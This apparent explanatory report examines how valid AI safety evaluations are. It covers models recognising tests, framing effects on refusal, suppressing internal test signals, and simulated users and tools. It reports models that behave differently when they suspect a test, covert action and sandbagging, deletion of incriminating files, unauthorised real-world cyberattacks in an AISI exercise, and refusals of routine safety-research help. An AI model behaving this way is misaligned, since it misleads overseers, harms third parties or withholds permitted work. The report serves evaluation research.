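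Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant would help someone empty a stolen bank account. The theft may lead the model to treat the request as a test, but it can't be removed because it is what the evaluation tests, and a real thief's request would involve a theft too. The evaluator can remove the exam format, the invented company names and the overly neat story, then have a judge label the revised requests, along with real requests of the same kind, as tests or real use. If the judge labels 60% of the synthetic requests and 55% of the real ones as tests, the subject accounts for most of the test labels. If the real figure is only 5%, artifacts in the synthetic requests are the more likely cause, and more realistic material could help.

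OpenAI's 5.38% cannot be the real-use figure in that comparison, because it covers ChatGPT conversations of every kind, most of them harmless. The gap between it and the rate for alignment tests therefore reflects differences in the kinds of conversation as well as the effect of artifacts. The Petri studies made a closer comparison by including real conversations with vulnerable or malicious users, but each used at most 30 real transcripts per comparison.

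## Does recognising a test change how safely a model behaves?

Recognising a safety test biases the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers can ask whether a model is able to recognise a test, whether it mentions the test unprompted and whether it then acts differently. The answer to one of these questions can be a poor guide to the others.

### Recognising, mentioning and acting

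In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared signs of test recognition in the internal activity of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, with signs of it in their replies. In every model, a probe of the internal activity distinguished honesty-test prompts from real WildChat messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19. That correlation is imprecise because so few replies mentioned a test, and the probe may partly respond to the format of the prompts. Still, the models may have distinguished the two kinds of prompt thousands of times while almost never mentioning a test.

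A model can also stop mentioning a test in its reasoning and still behave differently in test-like settings. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in such settings. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

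A little algebra shows how the three questions fit together. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the inputs in a test. It fails on a share v of the inputs it recognises and a share u of those it doesn't. If it almost never mistakes real use for a test, and the inputs are otherwise alike, its real failure rate R is about u. The test's failure rate S is then

S = (1 − a)u + av

and the error caused by recognition is

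S − R = a(v − u)

Suppose a model fails 6% of the time in real use and at the same rate on test inputs it doesn't recognise as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test inputs and fails on 1% of those, the test gives a failure rate of 2%, a third of the real one. If it fails on 11% of those instead, the test gives 10%, which is too high. Detection studies estimate only how often models recognise tests. The size and direction of the error depend on how much recognition raises or lowers the failure rate, which is much harder to measure.

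### Telling a model that it is in a test

One approach is to send the same request in two contexts. Nayan and colleagues call the resulting difference the safety validity gap:

SVG = |M₁ − M₂|

M₁ and M₂ are values of the same safety measure, such as the refusal rate, in two contexts that differ only in how much they resemble a test. The signed difference is also reported because the absolute value doesn't show which context looked safer.

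In the first experiment, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answered 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%). The drop in refusals was mostly offset by a rise in replies that the grading could not classify, from 72.1% to 77.6%. These figures therefore don't show that the model gave more harmful help when it refused less.

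The second experiment used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 35 models. Without any added framing, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. When the prompt described the situation as real, compliance fell to 12.2%. When the prompt announced that a grader would assess the reply, it fell to 13.2%. Two other framings left the average almost unchanged, although presenting the request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30.1 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. (A cruder grader that searched for keywords found only one.)

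The remark about a grader and the remark about a real situation both made the models more cautious, and the two averages differ by only one point. If the models behaved better because they believed they were in a test, the remark about a real situation should have made them less cautious. A likely explanation is that both remarks suggest the reply will have consequences.

Nayan and colleagues also found that models that were better at recognising tests in transcripts tended to change their behaviour less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79), even after controlling for model size. Better recognition therefore does not necessarily mean a larger safety validity gap, at least in these models, most of which had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

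Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found larger effects in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They put 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests to each model in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The baseline prompt said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The table shows how much refusals rose, in percentage points, when the researchers added a note:

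| Added note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Replies logged and reviewed by an AI safety team | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Computer-style tag marking a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Plain statement that this is a safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests for every model in every language, by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. An English-only study would therefore have understated the effect. In the Indian languages, the statement also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3%.

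Garg and colleagues' design separates the effect of safety review from that of ordinary monitoring, but it does not separate a model's belief that it is being tested from a reminder to be careful. The note about the safety team also mentioned usage policies, which would be a reason for caution in any setting. None of the notes stated that the conversation was real, so the study lacks the comparison that complicated Nayan and colleagues' result. Few tests are signalled this openly. A model that infers a test from an overly neat story may react less strongly than one that reads about it in the prompt, or in a different way.

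### Editing the model's reasoning

Researchers can avoid these announcements by studying cases in which a model raises the possibility of a test itself. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, had Qwen3-32B answer 55 harmful requests 500 times each, choosing requests that often led it to mention a test. They then sorted the replies by what the model's reasoning said about the test:

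| Reasoning before the reply | Share of replies that refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as willingness to refuse | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 77.2% |

These figures do not show that thinking about a test caused the refusals. A blatant request for a bomb recipe may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri partly dealt with this by comparing replies to the same request. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it described a test of ability and 25.2% when it described a test of safety. Even so, the model might have been more likely to mention safety when its reasoning was already heading towards refusal.

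Researchers can test whether the words in a model's reasoning affect its behaviour by editing them and letting the model continue. Zhuang and Aranguri started with reasoning that did not mention a test and inserted a sentence saying what the user was testing. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect. According to the results section, the sentences about safety raised compliance, but according to the discussion, they led to more refusals. The discussion is consistent with the other results, so the terms are probably swapped in the results section. In either case, the experiment compares beliefs about what a test measures and does not show how the model would behave if it believed the request was real.

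OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this in 2025 in work led by Bronson Schoen. They built scenarios that gave a model a reason to take covert action, their term for withholding or distorting information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert action became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from the model's reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the scenario stayed the same.

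In the same study, special training cut the rate of covert action in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but it also made the trained models more aware of being evaluated. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because the tests used different methods, and it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the model recognised the scenarios in the first test more easily. If so, part of the thirtyfold reduction would not carry over to real use.

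Other researchers have found much weaker effects. According to Heidari and colleagues, *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) compared replies in which open reasoning models mentioned a test with replies in which they did not, and also inserted such mentions into the models' reasoning. Both methods showed at most a limited effect on benchmark results. Heidari and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom, in which stated awareness raised the refusal rate of another open model, Kimi K2.5.

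These findings can all be correct, because the studies used different models and tests. Thinking about evaluation can make little difference when a model would refuse or accept the request anyway, but it can have a larger effect in a scenario where the temptation is strong and the reason to resist is weak.

Editing a model's reasoning also measures the effect of mentioning a test, which may differ from the effect of recognising one. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test, the model still mentioned one in 66% of the continuations. The prompt and the earlier reasoning had apparently already led the model towards the remark. Deleting it would then leave the recognition in place, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of recognition. Inserting a remark can overestimate that effect by drawing the model's attention to something it would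 have ignored.

### Suppressing the internal signal

Anthropic tried to reach recognition that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", then weakened those patterns while the model worked. They repeated this with several patterns on tests that tempted the model to misbehave:

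| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, patterns weakened | Misbehaviour, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The strongest intervention removed most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over its predecessor on the invented temptations, but most of the advantage remained on research sabotage. Neither better values nor recognition of the test can therefore explain the whole improvement on both tests.

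The 8–9% figure probably overstates the typical effect, because it is the highest result from many attempts and most patterns gave between 0% and 5%. Random disruption is less likely to explain the misbehaviour, because weakening ten randomly chosen patterns by the same amount produced none. Anthropic still could not rule out that the interventions had damaged the model's reasoning or weakened its sense of right and wrong along with its recognition of tests. A pattern that responds to suspicious content may also be useful outside tests. For example, an assistant should recognise that a fraudulent email is suspicious, and one that no longer does may follow harmful instructions whether or not it thinks they are real.

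In one scenario, the model had a chance to delete files that incriminated it before a compliance check. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but deleted the files when the researchers weakened a pattern associated with testing. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. The evidence was weaker when the researchers did not alter the patterns. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the patterns' natural strength predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance in replies that did not mention a test.

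The effect can also go in the opposite direction. When Nayan and colleagues shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B towards "deployment", the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by 7.5 percentage points. Shifting it towards "evaluation" raised the share by the same amount, and random changes had no such effect. Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker model than Sonnet 4.5, and the test used direct harmful requests instead of temptations. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a model's internal signal for testing always makes it behave better.

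Results from newer models have not made the size of the effect much clearer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity could largely be used to tell tests from real use. The company had so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Learning about tests from documents

A model might also learn what tests look like without learning to mention them. Heidari and colleagues report that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) gave models extra training on synthetic documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks but did not mention being tested, so a monitor that searched their reasoning for such remarks would not have detected a problem.

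The documents may have taught the models to recognise tests and behave better in them, in which case the higher scores would not carry over to conversations with real users. Or the descriptions of safety tests may have taught the models what safe behaviour looks like, in which case at least some of the improvement would be real. Comparing the models' replies to real harmful requests before and after the training would help to separate these explanations. The same question applies to other language models, because they learn from large collections of online text, which can include papers about safety tests.

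### Better because someone is watching, worse because nothing seems real

A model that expects to be graded has a reason to behave safely if it thinks the grader rewards safety, but it may guess wrongly what the grader rewards. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that it should follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones. Zhuang and Aranguri's comparison of ability and safety is consistent with this, because a model that thinks the user is checking whether it can follow instructions has a reason to comply.

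OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario's story. It compared a version of o3 from late in its training for general ability with the finished model, which had also had safety training. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another scenario, the model learned that a high score would prevent its release, and misbehaviour meant deliberately doing badly. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming and misbehaviour rose or fell together in both scenarios, which does not prove that one caused the other but contradicts the idea that a model thinking about its graders will always act more safely.

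A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions can't hurt anyone. In a cybersecurity exercise, breaking into a computer is often the task. Anthropic investigated four incidents in 2026 in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed the instructions would have had a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Its behaviour there would be weak evidence of what it would do if it knew the computers belonged to somebody.

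The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the agents could do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

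*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. If a model makes such attacks because it believes the scenario is fictional, correcting that belief should reduce the attacks. An evaluator can test this by replaying a scenario with an added statement that the target is a real person with no connection to the exercise.

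Either result would have at least two possible explanations. A fall in attacks would suggest that the belief mattered, but the statement might also have worked as a reminder to be careful, like the notes in Garg and colleagues' study. If the rate stayed the same, the model might have believed the statement and attacked anyway, which would be more worrying, or it might have already suspected a fictional exercise and treated the statement about a real person as part of the fiction.

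Comparing an older model with a newer one in the same scenario raises a similar problem. If the newer model attacks less often, it may be safer, or it may recognise the test more often. In the earlier formula, S could be lower because u is lower, which would benefit real people, or because a is higher and v is low, which would not.

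## Do simulated users and tools stand in for real ones?

A test with a single prompt measures only one reply, but some failures appear later. An assistant may give in and offer bad advice after a user has complained three times, and an agent may take hundreds of steps before it deletes the wrong file. To test such behaviour, an evaluator has to simulate each user message or tool response as the test runs, because it depends on what the model has just done and can't be written in advance.

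Mistakes in the simulation therefore build up. Suppose that 2% of simulated turns contain something a real user or tool would not have produced, and that each such mistake changes the direction of the conversation. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of 30-turn conversations will contain none. In the rest, the messages after the first mistake may be realistic in themselves, but they belong to a conversation that would not have happened with real users and tools.

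### Medical advice

A randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), compared real and simulated users. The 1,298 human participants received medical scenarios and had to name the likely condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. When a language model played the patient, the figure was about 61%, which was closer to the human result than the direct test but still at least 26 points too high. The researchers concluded that the simulation did not predict the failures they found with people. The participants were acting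 out written scenarios, so people who are really ill might do better or worse.

A simulated user can make a test too easy by volunteering information. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated users separately from the agents they talk to, gives the example of a customer who states a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The task was meant to test whether the agent would collect such details. Similarly, if a simulated patient mentioned straight away that they were about to drive, the test could not show whether a medical assistant would have asked.

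### Simulated customers

The largest comparison of simulated users with people uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop while following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead, then ran the same 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every run.

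The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following instructions; one of them sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

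The transcripts suggest that simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave fuller replies. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode, later wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, wrote straight away that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

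The 63.6% may be too high, because a GPT-5 judge removed conversations in which people had role-played badly or made up details, whereas a real company has to serve customers who get details such as order numbers wrong. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. τ-bench's automatic score is also a doubtful measure of what customers experienced, because people considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successes.

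An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| Habit | People | Standard prompt | Humanlike prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
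| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages changing the request | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The first two habits moved closer to the human figures, but the other three moved further away. Within groups of similarly difficult tasks, the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator also grew, from 18 to 29 percentage points.

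### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied τ-bench's shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close to the simulated rate.

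The match is much worse when the levels are compared one by one. If hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ the rate with simulated customers and wᵢ the level's share of the human conversations, the average gap is

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The figure for the American participants was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

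Chance could explain part of the first result. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail it in all five runs about 17% of the time, so the agent could probably complete some of the "impossible" tasks occasionally. The second result is harder to explain by chance. The agent averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks, so in a second set of simulated runs, its success rate on tasks at the 60% level should rise slightly, not fall to 39%. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

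Using a single simulated customer also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

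Simulated and real conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with real ones. Most of the failures with real customers began with the customer, for instance through a misunderstanding. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might improve how the agent carries out orders when it needed to handle confused customers better.

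### Can better simulators rank assistants?

The two τ-bench studies each measured people's success with only one agent, so they cannot show whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide more favourable evidence on ranking. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. In each conversation, a person worked on a mathematics problem or a document with one assistant, then rated that assistant. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistants.

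For each task, the researchers sorted the ratings into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or document type. With a basic simulator, Spearman's ρ between human and simulated ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also received a profile of the person it was imitating, including details such as message length or preferred writing style. A simulated mathematics conversation with a profile cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

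The profiles came from the same conversations that served as the standard for comparison, so they may have included information about how a particular conversation went. An evaluator would not have that information for a new group of users. The document result also has a limitation, because it rests on nine assistants and people gave seven of them similar ratings. The other two were weak assistants from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and they may account for much of the correlation.

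*KnowSim* (2026) used a similar procedure but first removed differences between levels, so that easy distinctions between them could not raise the correlation. The correlations between simulated and human results ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, depending on the task and the quality measured. Each was based on 18 data points, and only the highest was statistically significant.

Training a simulator on other people's messages might work better than prompting one, if the messages are real. In an experiment behind HumanLM, a user simulator from Stanford, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 real replies, using the same method and computing power. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes the results. Each model was rewarded for writing replies close in meaning to those in its data. The reward rose steadily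 for the model trained on synthetic replies but barely moved for the one trained on real replies.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable both kinds of reply were to a third model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while real replies covered a much wider and less predictable range. When asked whether social media was ruining people's lives, models agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. Real users also mocked the question or pointed out that ignoring politics is a privilege.

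The model may have learned something from real people even though its reward stayed flat. When replies vary this much, even a good imitation of one user may differ greatly from what another wrote. Still, a developer who tested the training method only on synthetic replies would have judged it a success. A model trained on real replies can also be a poor simulator for other purposes. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a version of HumanLM trained to express opinions, one of the four specialised models, scored 46.9 out of 100 for resemblance to human customers. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

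### Simulated patients in distress

Simulated users are most attractive for tests that could harm real people, such as conversations about suicide or delusions. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with simulated depressed patients to conversations in which people had played or described depressed patients. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still repeating the same problems with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn, and their mood changed from negative to positive in much the same way each time.

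The simulated patients talked to a language model acting as the therapist, which might have contributed to their quick recovery, although Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern with a second therapist model. The human conversations were also partly acted, because privacy rules prevent access to real therapy sessions. If real patients improve as slowly as the human ones did here, a test with simulated patients will miss an assistant that handles the first few messages well but starts to reinforce despair after an hour, because the simulated patients will have cheered up by then.

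*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated patient a map of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, to make the patients more realistic. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid people, and the isolation might increase the anxiety. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients for 15 minutes each and rated their authenticity at 4.60 out of 5, higher than three earlier simulators.

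The researchers then used 42 simulated users to test how three assistants handled long conversations with vulnerable people. GPT-4o had the highest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the failures resembled ones that psychologists had found by playing patients themselves, which supports using the method to look for failures. But no real patients took part, so nobody knows whether the scores, or even the ranking, would be the same with them. Li and colleagues say their safety estimates depend on the simulator's validity. A professional's rating can't establish this, because a simulated patient can seem authentic for 15 minutes and still recover too quickly over several hours.

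### Rebuilding a research laboratory

Tests of agents also need a convincing workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They modified Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by copying its tools and how it sends requests and manages long sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and wrote the tool outputs.

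Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment may look unrealistic, as when a tool returns obviously fake results or a user does not behave like a real one. Better software can fix this, but it cannot remove signs that come from the task itself, such as a request to train away another model's wish to preserve itself.

To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, the researchers took real sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code and had a language model summarise the task in each. They then ran the same tasks in the simulated workplace. Because the tasks matched, a model would have to rely mainly on the environment to tell the sessions apart. Three Claude models were shown pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5,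 was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance.

When the simulated sessions contained sabotage scenarios instead of ordinary tasks, all three models recognised them as tests more often. They often mentioned in their reasoning that the work was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate the test, because a model given the same sensitive work in reality might be just as suspicious. The argument is reasonable, but checking it would require real sessions of the same kind, and companies probably don't yet give models much work this sensitive.

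The near-chance results on ordinary tasks may also have explanations other than realism. AISI's staff test AI systems, so some of their real sessions may look like tests. For instance, one researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake evaluations for real use. The real sessions also all contained Sonnet 4.5's replies, while each judge's simulated sessions contained that judge's own replies. In earlier experiments, a writer's style affected such judgments.

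Unlike most real users, the simulator, Sonnet 4.5, could return to an earlier point and try again if the tested model refused or mentioned a test. A model that refuses at first and then cooperates counts as cooperative if the evaluator looks only at the last attempt, but as refusing if a refusal on any attempt counts. Souly and colleagues therefore reported results separately for the last attempt, any attempt and the average.

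The simulation produced no confirmed case of sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few sessions, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research in the simulation. AISI staff twice met similar refusals from Sonnet 4.5 in their own work, once when they only wanted help formatting descriptions of the test scenarios. Two anecdotes can't confirm the rate of refusal, but they show that such refusals also happen outside the simulated workplace.

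### Imitating the tools

A coding agent's tools depend on files and online services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session while GPT-5.4 wrote the tools' replies.

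A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real ending and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. With no extra help for the tool simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This realism win rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the simulator could do four things:

- look up what the tools had returned in the original session;
- run commands in a copy of the code as it had been at the time;
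- search a database of earlier tool calls and their replies;
- read from online services without changing anything.

The original session was useful partly because it kept the failures that occurred, such as a service that did not respond. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator whose tools always work could make an agent look safer than it is.

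However, the recorded replies help less when the new model does something the old one did not. If GPT-5.4 read a file and GPT-5.5 tries to delete it, the original session contains no reply to the deletion. New kinds of misbehaviour are likely to involve actions the old model did not take, so the simulator may be least reliable where the evaluator most needs it. An average win rate would hardly show this if most sessions stay close to the original.

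### Looking real and failing as often

It is tempting to conclude that if a judge cannot tell simulated sessions from real ones, the model must fail equally often in both. A simple calculation shows how much would follow. Let R be the failure rate in real sessions and S the rate in simulated ones. Suppose a judge sees one session of each kind and uses only the failures to tell them apart, tossing a coin when they give no clue. Its accuracy is ½ + |R − S|/2. If A is the accuracy of the best possible judge, which must do at least as well, then

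|R − S| ≤ 2A − 1

If the best possible judge were right 62% of the time, the failure rates could still differ by up to 24 percentage points. At 50.5%, the accuracy that corresponds to OpenAI's win rate, they could differ by up to 1 point. That difference is small for a common failure but large for a rare one. In 100,000 sessions, 1 point is 1,000 failures, and many of the failures that OpenAI tracks in chats occur fewer than 100 times.

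Even this limit holds only for the best possible judge, and a language model may miss signs that another judge would notice. Williams and colleagues also alternated between adjusting the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, so the final simulator may be tuned to that judge.

A serious error can be nearly impossible for a judge to detect. For example, OpenAI's forecast of the rate of calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, yet a judge relying only on the difference between the forecast and real rates would pick the real reply 50.02% of the time. Detecting such a small advantage over chance would take millions of comparisons.

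A simulation can also be easy to recognise and still give the right failure rate. GPT-5-mini's dashes would reveal that a customer is simulated, but they probably have little effect on whether an agent books the right flight. Removing them would raise the realism win rate without making the test more accurate. Evaluators should prioritise differences that change what the tested model does, such as a simulated customer volunteering every detail.

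Williams and colleagues directly compared failure rates in simulation and real use. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on its own past sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in its real work at OpenAI. This is better evidence than the win rate, but it is the easiest case, because a model repeating its own work will often make the same tool calls and can receive the recorded replies. AISI could not make this comparison for sabotage because it confirmed no cases in the simulation and had no measured rate from real use.

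## How can a small set of real inputs check and correct a synthetic test?

The UK AI Security Institute had no real sabotage to compare with its simulated research laboratory. But many evaluators can get a few hundred natural inputs from volunteers, public collections or their own logs, and use them to measure a synthetic test's error and remove much of it. They first decide what the score will be used for, then draw a random sample of natural inputs and build a matching synthetic input for each. Next they compare the natural and synthetic versions at the level this use requires, correct the synthetic result and report their method.

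### The sample and its twins

To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator must draw natural inputs at random from the use in question. Picking the interesting ones would repeat the problem with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were real but unrepresentative. To rank two assistants, the evaluator gives both every pair and checks whether results on the synthetic twins predict which natural inputs only one assistant fails on. To check individual failures, it is better to start from the synthetic failures, search the logs for similar natural inputs and count how many failures were false alarms, because a random sample will contain few inputs like the ones that caused them.

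The synthetic twin of each real input must come from the same process as the rest of the synthetic set. For text, the evaluator can reduce each real request to a short description of its topic, aim and tone, then have the generator write a new request from the description alone. A close paraphrase would produce results closer to those of the original, but the comparison would then test paraphrases, which the large synthetic set does not contain.

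Chance differences between runs can hide the agreement within a pair. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on objects placed in several starting positions. For each position, they simulated 20 slightly different placements of the object and averaged the results. Someone evaluating a chatbot could likewise collect 20 replies to each twin, which costs little and uses no additional real inputs.

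### Adding the difference back

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a few true measurements with many cheap predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. Badithela and colleagues applied it to simulated tests. With N inputs in the large synthetic set and n pairs, the estimate of the real failure rate is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

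Here sⱼ is 1 if the system fails on synthetic input j and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the results for real input i and its twin. The first average may be badly wrong, but the twins have the same error on average, so subtracting their results cancels it.

Take again the assistant that should not help people spy on their partners, with a true failure rate of 14.3%. Suppose a very large synthetic set, with the same mix of requests as real traffic, gives 10.8%. The evaluator draws 200 real requests, builds their twins and gets these results:

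| | Twin fails | Twin passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real request fails | 14 | 11 |
| Real request passes | 5 | 170 |

The assistant fails on 12.5% of the real requests and 9.5% of their twins. Adding this 3-point difference to the 10.8% failure rate on the full synthetic set gives 13.8%, which is closer to the true rate than the 12.5% from the real requests alone. The sample of real requests happened to be easy, since the assistant failed less often on their twins than on the full synthetic set.

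*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the synthetic results count:

R̂ = r̄ + λ(S − s̄)

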